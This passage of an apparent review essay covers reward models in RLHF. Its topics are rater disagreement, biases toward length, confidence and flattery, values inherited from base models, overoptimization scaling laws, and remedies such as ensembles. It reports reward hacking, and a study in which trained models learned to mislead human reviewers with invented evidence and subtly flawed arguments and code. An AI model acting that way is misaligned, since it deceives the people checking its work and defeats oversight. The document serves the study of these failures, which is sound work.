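Raters often disagree because their situations differ, but averaging treats their disagreement as noise around a correct answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not appear in the reward model's input, including who the rater is and what instructions they had.

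In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The table adds invented values to this example, on a scale where higher is better for the student:

| Group | Share of raters | Answer mentions the grant | Answer leaves it out |
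|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Lower-income students | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| Average over everyone | | 4 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant is much better on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the fitted reward model scores the answer without it ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, points higher. If the poorer students lost 2,000 units by missing the grant instead of 20, the gap would still be 1.39, because each of them can only choose one answer over the other. Collecting a million more comparisons from the same population would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

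Pretrained reward models have this problem too. Such a model very likely contains the information that the grant matters a great deal to poor students, since people often write about college costs. But it is then trained to predict raters' choices, and the best prediction is that 80% of raters will want the grant left out. If the prompt gave the family's income, the reward model could score the same answer differently for different students.

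Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers compared equally often, ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win. This voting rule is called the Borda count, and under it the ranking of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of comparisons against B and 60% against C, so its average is 60%. Answer B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70% and it ranks first. Without C, answer A would rank first. The developer who chooses which answers to compare therefore influences which one wins.

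They also prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone. The ranking is still correct if the disagreement behaves like noise with the same distribution for every answer, which is why pooling raters works well for ordinary carelessness. The Pell Grant case violates that condition.

Ignoring how strongly people feel has some advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Equal votes are also a reasonable way to settle questions of taste. But comparison data doesn't distinguish a question of taste from one that determines whether a student can afford college.

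Hidden context also arises when a developer combines data collected under different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to each set of choices and to both combined, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model fitted to the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of these prompts, and the one fitted to the harmlessness data did so on 3.7%. But the harmlessness model matched people's judgments of helpfulness only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The combined model was in between, scoring the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the prompts and matching judgments of helpfulness 68.2% of the time.

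Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Raters with different instructions disagree about an answer that is helpful but harmful, so its range is wide. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the 25.1% to 13.4% in the best case and lowered agreement on helpfulness by only two points. This would not reliably fix the problem in the grant example, where both answers are contested and the votes contain no information about the size of the loss.

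### What people ask for in their own words

Asking people directly avoids some of the limits of comparisons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine giving an AI model a set of core principles, and to describe in two to five sentences how it should and should not behave. One researcher coded every answer for the values it mentioned, using a scheme from psychology adapted to chatbots, and a second independently coded a tenth of the answers.

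Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents. No other value reached 25%, and friendliness, usefulness, politeness and safety each had between 21% and 23%.

People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Most wrote only that answers should be factual or accurate. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted expert consensus and reliable sources, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. A few wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. On a question where experts agree and a vocal minority disagrees, a rater who wants the consensus and a rater who wants the unpopular view could choose different answers and each say that theirs was more truthful.

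Other requests directly contradicted each other. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether a model should seem human, and of those, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Some wanted emotional support even though they knew the sympathy would be false, while one called humanlike behavior "very creepy". Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on content, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them.

A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn from comparisons that abusive language is bad in a letter to a landlord and acceptable in a villain's speech. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore go too far when they argue that comparisons cannot capture preferences that depend on context, such as a wish that the model avoid abusive language unless the user asks for it. But the prompt doesn't help when two people type the same words and want different things.

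The study has weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. The two human coders agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample includes only one African country. Respondents wrote about 40 words on average, so their answers record what came to mind first. Nobody asked the model to be forgiving, for example, but some people may still want it to be. An open question, like a corpus, misses what people take for granted. The results are better evidence that people's requests differ than of how common each request is.

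### Length, agreement, confidence and familiarity

Reward models can also infer the wrong preferences from the choices they are trained on. To test this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They compared people's choices on 100 pairs of answers per feature with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

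The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of the pairs overall. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, they disagreed only around 15% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the human verdicts, since each one came from only three people.

Part of the problem came from a fairly small bias in the training data. In 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one answer had the feature, people chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices, at −0.12 on average, but positively with a reward model's choices, at +0.36. The reward models probably learned to favor lists and technical terms because these often appear in answers that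 are good for other reasons. Adding training examples in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can create a bias toward short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a public benchmark, with school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a right answer of about 180 words each, plus a padded version of the right answer that averaged 477 words. An older model was no better than chance at choosing between the two short answers, but it usually scored the padded right answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the bias toward length, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. The Soviet targets for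 window glass led to a similar overcorrection.

Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five models scored the direct one above the hedged one. The bias against doubt is stronger than any bias toward emphatic certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes earlier tests in which plain statements scored higher than emphatically certain ones, and hedged statements got negative scores.

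This bias matters because people act on tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that participants relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested. The bias also conflicts with what people request, since many PRISM respondents wanted a model to admit when it is unsure. A rater comparing two answers may find the confident one more useful, and a rater who misses an error cannot reward the other answer for warning that it might be wrong.

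On agreement with the user, by contrast, the reward models in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues copied people fairly well. People chose the fawning answer about half the time, and the models chose it at a similar rate. Because people did not penalize flattery, fitting their choices more closely would not fix the problem. Fein and colleagues also found this bias in current reward models. Their main remedy identifies a direction in the model's internal numbers that tracks an unwanted feature and removes it, which worked for length and hedging but not for agreement with the user. They suspect that agreement is too closely tied to real quality to remove this way, and a good answer does often agree with the user.

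Familiar phrasing is another source of error. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes research that traces the sameness of chatbot writing partly to human preference data, because raters tend to choose text that sounds typical. That could help explain why later training strengthened favorites like oak and the river of time. But preferring predictable text is not always a mistake, since text to which a model assigns a very low probability is often incoherent. A rater is right to reject incoherent text, but the data record that choice the same way as the rejection of a fresh idea.

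### Values that no rater chose

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the original model's values remain in ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

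In an earlier study, members of the team used reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one favored variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To see whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a psychological dictionary that separates agency (individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills") from communion (relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed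 for the worst thing. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43), which psychologists call a small to medium difference and Christian and colleagues call medium.

In both model families, the ten highest-scoring words still included, on average, more about communion (relationships) than about agency (achievement). The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

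Small Gemma and Llama chat models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, and so did their base versions. Christian and colleagues compared each of three Gemma chat models with each of seven Llama chat models. In all 21 pairs, the Llama model gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did. With few exceptions, the gap was larger for larger models.

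They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. With around 100,000 comparisons, the gap mostly closed. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion even more than the Gemma one did, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Some public reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve features of the original model.

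These experiments started from chat models that Google and Meta had already trained on their own data, so the results don't isolate the effects of pretraining. The evidence that the difference began earlier comes from the base versions. The one-word answers tested are much shorter than the paragraphs that reward models usually score, although earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

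An optimist can welcome this result, since step 3 of the optimistic argument requires inheritance from pretraining. A reward model that started from random weights would rank love above gravel only by chance unless raters had compared them. People prize both love and freedom, and a difference of this size might fall well inside the region that Grace thinks human values occupy.

The other reading is that the reward model contains values that no rater chose. Two companies could hire the same raters, ask them the same questions and still train reward models that score responses differently, because one started from Llama and the other from Gemma. A company that picked its base model for speed or price may not know about this difference.

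The training runs give some support to this second reading. As training went on, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". Training on the raters' comparisons therefore brought the two models closer together, and the remaining gap partly reflected a value that the raters' choices had worked against. The optimistic reading still seems right about most of what a reward model inherits, which is the same across all the base models. But that shared part isn't necessarily correct, because the base models learned from similar text and could share its omissions.

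### Preferences in place of values

Both readings require that someone can say what the reward model should contain. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think the field has largely avoided that question. They started from four influential papers, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers that cite them. They kept 94 that dealt with aligning AI to values and coded each by hand.

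Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers they reviewed neither define nor describe values, and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% base values on principles. About 91% do not specify whose values they mean, and 77% of the papers that used human raters don't report how many. Smart and colleagues trace the use of preferences to economics, where the theory of revealed preference is used to infer what people want from what they choose. They argue that this approach commits researchers to treating values as individual, fixed and measurable on one scale. They also found that researchers maximize some measure of utility in 87% of the papers.

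The percentages are less reliable than they appear. Smart and colleagues report that coders agreed about 85% of the time overall, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. Coders agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, which is only modestly better than chance given how common the answer "no" was. The sample is also biased toward the conclusion. All four starting papers concern learning from feedback or preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too, and work on values in philosophy or law would seldom qualify.

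Their main complaint still holds despite these problems. Without an account of values beyond the preferences of a particular group of raters, a reward model can be wrong only by failing to predict those raters, so a model that predicted all the votes about the Pell Grant would count as perfect.

### Written principles and the models that apply them

A constitution addresses this complaint by stating what the developer wants, and it can handle several of the cases that comparisons handle badly. The developer can instruct the judging model, in a written principle, to give extra weight to serious harm to a few people, so an answer that mentions the grant could win even if most users find it dull. The developer can also require sources for factual claims and several views on contested moral questions, instead of leaving raters to vote with different ideas of truth. A constitution can separate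 default behavior from what users may request. Outsiders can read it and object to particular sentences, which is much harder with 100,000 anonymous choices.

Developers can be even more specific by giving the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for the college question might give three points for naming aid the student could claim, two for correct deadlines and one for stating what is uncertain. The separate scores show why an answer won, which a comparison does not. Rubrics may work very well for a bounded task with a known standard.

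The disadvantage of a rubric is that it is a list of explicit indicators, like those Soviet planners used. A response earns no credit for a point the rubric's writers forgot, such as warning a student that one scholarship will reduce another. A general principle such as "be helpful to people in hardship" leaves out much less, but the judging model has to decide what counts as hardship and help.

The choice of principles can be narrow as well. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticize the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for drawing on a short list of sources, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the rules of AI laboratories. To address cultural differences, the constitution used instructions such as choosing the answer least likely to offend a "non-western audience", which treats non-western people as one group. They found only one effort to involve the public in writing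 a constitution, and it was limited to Americans. This is a fault in how developers have used the method so far, and they could consult more people without changing how it works.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models also differed sharply from people on length and vagueness. Newer models may do better, and the experiment did not test constitutions or rubrics. An explicit instruction to penalize flattery might remove much of the effect, but developers would have to write a similar instruction for each bias they know about, and the list of known biases keeps growing.

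*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists judges' tendencies to choose longer answers, more assertive answers and answers in a particular position. It also describes judges that choose the later of two answers because they treat it as a second thought about the first. *OffsetBias* (2024) described judges that chose an answer containing a well-known fact or idiom over one that did what the user asked. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites studies in which judges scored their own writing higher than other writing, apparently because it was easier for them to predict. The judges also favored models that shared their training data or ancestry. The paper itself finds that later training makes a model write more predictably but barely changes what it prefers as a judge, so any preference for predictable text in the finished judge must have been mostly present before that training.

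Replacing many human raters with a single judging model also removes a protection against bias. Human raters have different biases, and some of these cancel out when a developer pools enough raters. If a single model overrates confident answers, it will do so in all its comparisons, so collecting more of them makes the result look more certain without correcting the error.

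## Experiments that optimize against a learned reward

A reward model's errors do harm only when optimization leads to answers that the model misjudges. To measure this, researchers track both the reward model's score and the true value of the resulting answers as they optimize harder. The score takes almost no compute, but measuring true value requires people to judge new answers at every level of optimization. Single judgments are so noisy that a smooth curve would take an enormous number of them. Most experiments therefore use a stronger model in place of people.

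### A stronger model in place of people

Researchers choose a large reward model and treat its score, called the gold reward, as the true value of an answer. They use this model to label pairs of answers, train a smaller reward model (the proxy) on those labels, and optimize against the proxy alone. They then score the results with both models.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set the pattern for later experiments. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

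They optimized against each proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It does not change the policy, and a larger n means harder optimization.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado answer at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts. As optimization increases, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold reward rises and then falls.

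### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the distance from the starting policy. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n answers is n·u^(n−1) times as likely to fall at position u as a single answer is. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, and since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers, it comes to:

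KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a distance of 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for 60,000. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that these values are upper limits. The real distance is smaller if, for instance, the policy often produces the same answer twice.

Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves describe the gold reward well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are:

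best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − c·ln d)

The constant a reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and c reflects how quickly its errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results accurately. This is much stronger evidence than a curve that only summarized data the team already had.

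The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n this is at d = a/(2c), where the gain is a²/(4c). The table uses invented constants, a = 0.6 and c = 0.12, with gains in standard deviations of the gold reward:

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.71 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.70 |
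| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Halving c would double the maximum gain to 1.5 and move the peak to 200 billion answers, far more than anyone would draw. A moderately better proxy could therefore make overoptimization by best-of-n irrelevant in practice.

Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/c − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the peak is 0.90, at a divergence of 20. The gain falls to zero at a divergence of 148, and beyond that the trained policy is worse than the initial one.

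These divergences are not comparable across methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, though it reached a higher peak in these experiments. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for another.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. The regressional form, caused by normally distributed noise in the proxy, would have made the gains smaller without causing a decline.

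### Larger proxies and more comparisons

For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every reward model size, while c fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model delayed the decline and raised the peak, but it did not make early training more productive.

The proxies were built on the same kind of pretrained model as GPT-3, and optimization still exploited their errors, which is evidence against the case for learned values. But a model with a few million parameters can't have learned much about what people value, and larger proxies held up better, which supports the case. The experiment can't test whether this trend continues up to the best available reward model, because it requires a gold model better than the proxy, and no such gold model exists for the best one.

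The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy score and gold reward was also nearly the same, so across the two sizes tested, the more capable policy did not exploit the proxy more.

More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, while training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Otherwise, the effect of data followed no simple formula.

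Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model of the problem, the average gain in true value can't exceed a ceiling:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true value among possible answers, K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

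The ceiling combines two limits, one from how far the policy moves and one from the data. If values follow a bell curve, a policy that initially selects answers without regard to value can gain at most σ√(2K) by moving a distance K from its starting point. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even a perfect ranking of those answers allows nothing better than picking the best one, and the value of the best of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly as the number of draws grows.

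Suppose every compared answer suits the prompt, so p = 1, and K is large enough not to affect the ceiling. With 3,000 comparisons, ln(6,001) is 8.7 and the ceiling is √17.4, or about 4.2σ. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(600,001) is 13.3 and the ceiling is about 5.2σ. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about one standard deviation, and raising it by another would take about 86 million comparisons in total. The formula also suggests stopping at a KL divergence of about 13.3 with 300,000 comparisons, because further optimization cannot raise the ceiling but can exploit the proxy's errors more.

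To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold model. Their proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and found the number of draws at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. They also reweighted the answers by e^(score × strength), which imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

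The best gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of ln M. That curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when labels always matched the gold reward, and about 95% to 96% when noise changed a third of them. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted far worse.

The experiment is better evidence for the slow growth than for the exact formula. Each curve had two adjustable constants and only ten points to fit. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, though statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies.

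The experiment also can't check how high the ceiling is, because nobody knows p. If p were 1, the gains from searching over 8,192 answers, which allows a KL divergence of only 8, would have stopped growing after about 1,500 comparisons, but they kept growing. The test prompts were new, so none of the compared answers had been written for them. Taken literally, that makes both p and the ceiling zero, yet the proxies clearly helped. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a loose measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

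Pretraining is supposed to let a reward model apply what it learns about some answers to others. The theorem assumes that the values of different answers are independent and that comparisons are the only source of information about them, much as Marklund and colleagues assumed in their bound on what a designer must specify. But a pretrained reward model can recognize that an answer is cruel without having seen a comparison that involves it. The slow growth could mean that a proxy learns little from comparisons, or that it had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, so it doesn't show how much pretraining matters.

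### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some methods leave out the separate reward model. The best-known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which runs the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty backward. That policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), so any trained policy implies a reward for each answer:

r = β · ln(new probability / original probability)

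A policy implies the reward it would be best at maximizing, apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy directly to give the answers people preferred a higher implied reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different penalties for ranking a pair wrongly. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings of the KL penalty. Instead of using a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

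All three methods overoptimized. Quality rose and then fell as the allowed KL divergence grew. The curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fit these results. With a loose KL limit, models did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse during the rest. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Penalizing length did not solve the problem.

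Standard training measures did not reveal the problem. Among models of the same size, those whose implied rewards predicted people's preferences more accurately did not write better summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues explain part of the problem using a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C. Suppose raters compare A and B twice, each wins once, and nobody compares C with either. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so a policy that gives each of them half the probability has the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to C and splits the rest equally between A and B. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training doesn't prevent a policy from drifting toward answers that nobody has judged.

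Optimization can exploit a judge even when the model stays the same. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. This is one incident from Wahi's own work, but it shows that a limit on training would not prevent all optimization against a score.

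### When true value keeps rising

Some writers treat this decline as certain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as the inevitable result of reducing complex human aims to a simple score and then optimizing it. Wahi disagrees, because a single number can rank answers correctly for a particular task. For example, if a proxy overstates every answer's value by the same amount, the answer with the highest score is still the best one.

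What matters is how true value changes along the proxy's ranking. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four cases for best-of-n and similar methods:

| True value near the bottom of the ranking | True value near the top | Effect of optimizing harder |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Keeps helping |
| Rises | Falls | Helps, then harms |
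| Falls | Rises | Harms, then helps |
| Falls | Falls | Harms from the start |

Their claim that true value can change direction at most once as optimization increases, whatever its relation to the proxy, is too general. Suppose that an answer at position u in the ranking has a true value of u − 0.8u⁵ + 0.2u⁵⁰. True value rises at both ends of this ranking, so according to the table, optimization keeps helping. But the average value under best-of-n climbs to 0.46 with three answers, falls to 0.35 with about 46, then climbs again toward 0.40. The table is reliable when true value changes direction no more than once along the ranking. Otherwise, a developer also has to check the middle of the ranking.

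The top row is the hopeful case for learned values. It requires only that, among the answers a reward model scores highest, those with higher scores are still better. The scores don't have to measure exactly how good each answer is. Gans's three-answer example showed that overall accuracy is poor evidence that this requirement is met.

### What the remedies achieve

**Limiting KL divergence.** Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that it worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. A penalty can therefore prevent the gold reward from declining, but only if the developer sets it to keep the model near the gold reward's peak, and the proxy score doesn't show where that peak is.

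Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by measuring true value on a sample of answers. Their method picks one of n answers with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), instead of always taking the top-scoring one, and they tune λ on the sample. In one test, they built a proxy that scored 95% of answers correctly but ranked the top 5% in reverse. When n was about 50 or more, the tuned method achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

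Fifty draws are enough because there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) that at least one lands in the faulty 5%, and best-of-n then chooses it. When a proxy disagrees with true value throughout, the best setting is λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the sample of true values from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that takes more compute, but either could share the proxy's mistakes.

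**Ensembles and pessimistic scoring.** A developer can fit several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose five models each give a good answer 0.8. Four give a bad answer 0.5, but the fifth mistakenly gives it 1.8. With the fifth model alone, the bad answer scores higher. Averaged over all five, the bad answer gets 0.76, so the good answer scores higher. If two models make the mistake, the bad answer's average rises to 1.02, which is above the good answer's 0.8. Pessimistic scoring, which uses the lowest of the five scores, still ranks the good answer first. If all five models make the mistake, both methods rank the bad answer first.

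Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Some reward hacking probably remains because the models in an ensemble share mistakes. Reward models built on the same base model inherit similar values, and reward models from different developers all gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt.

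Siththaranjan and colleagues roughly halved their reward model's preference for harmful answers by scoring each answer at the bottom of its predicted reward range. Their ranges reflected disagreement among raters, not uncertainty about unfamiliar answers, so the result may not carry over to overoptimization. Scoring answers pessimistically also marks down good answers that are unusual, which limits what optimization can discover.

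**Fresh labels.** Gao and colleagues used their curve to calculate the benefit of refitting the reward model to comparisons of the policy's new answers, but did not run the experiment. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds, refitting between rounds, the gold gain would rise by c·d·ln k. In the reinforcement-learning example above, four rounds would add 1.24 to the best single-round gain of 0.90.

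That figure is very optimistic, because the calculation assumes that each round is as productive as the first. Under the formula, the gain grows without limit as rounds become shorter, but Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail at some point. Fresh labels also correct only the proxy's errors in predicting the labels. If raters overlook a kind of mistake, they will overlook it again in the next round. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

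Of these remedies, larger reward models had the clearest measured benefit in the gold-reward experiments, where c fell steadily as reward model size increased. But a larger model fitted to the same labels only gets better at predicting those labels, so it would still reward leaving out the Pell Grant.

### The gold reward is also a learned model

All of these experiments use a model's judgments as the measure of true value. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work. Their experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want. Later experiments have the same weakness. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and Khalaf and colleagues, in their tests with trained proxies, used a reward model trained on human preferences.

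This could make overoptimization look milder than it is. A gold model fitted to the choices of raters who tolerate flattery would not penalize it, so if a policy learned to flatter, its gold reward could keep rising while its users were worse off.

Like the proxy, the gold model can fail on strange answers. In the riddle experiment, the winner among 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles. The gold model scored it at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The far end of a gold-reward curve is therefore the least trustworthy part, because the answers there are least like the gold model's training data. The decline itself is harder to dismiss, because it appears with several different gold models and with GPT-4 as judge, but its size by human standards remains uncertain.

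Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used people instead. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and one to people's general preferences between chatbot responses. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests of their own.

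Reviewers then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The correct verdicts came from people with no time limit and from full sets of software tests. Training raised the reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly changed.

The reviewers also became worse at spotting errors. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. In one setup, they chose the wrong one of two options 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. According to the reviewers' comments, the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments with subtle flaws. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes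 that reviewers look for.

A gold-reward experiment might not have revealed this. If the gold model had made the same mistakes as the reviewers, the scores it gave would have risen along with their approval, and the training would have looked successful.

The result comes from one study of two small models, and the reviewers had little time. People with unlimited time had been able to find the right answers, so longer or better-assisted review would probably catch many of the errors. A small model that can't get much better at a hard task may also have few ways to gain approval besides sounding convincing, whereas a stronger model could earn approval by being right. Still, the rewards were ordinary for RLHF, at least on the question-answering task, and nobody set out to train a misleading model. Contractors' preference for InstructGPT's answers is also a form of approval, so it can't show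 by itself how much of the improvement was real.

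## Experiments on whether values learned from text survive later training

According to step 4 of the optimistic argument, later training selects from the values a model learned in pretraining, so the finished model acts on them. Researchers have tested this by changing the pretraining text while keeping the later training the same. They have also trained finished models on a narrow task and checked the models' behavior on other tasks. In both kinds of experiment, the models were often much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

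### What a model reads about AI

Human writing contains a lot about AI, from descriptions of murderous computers in films to technical papers on machines that deceive their makers. A model prompted to act as an AI assistant might behave the way this writing portrays AI. To test this, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text per model.

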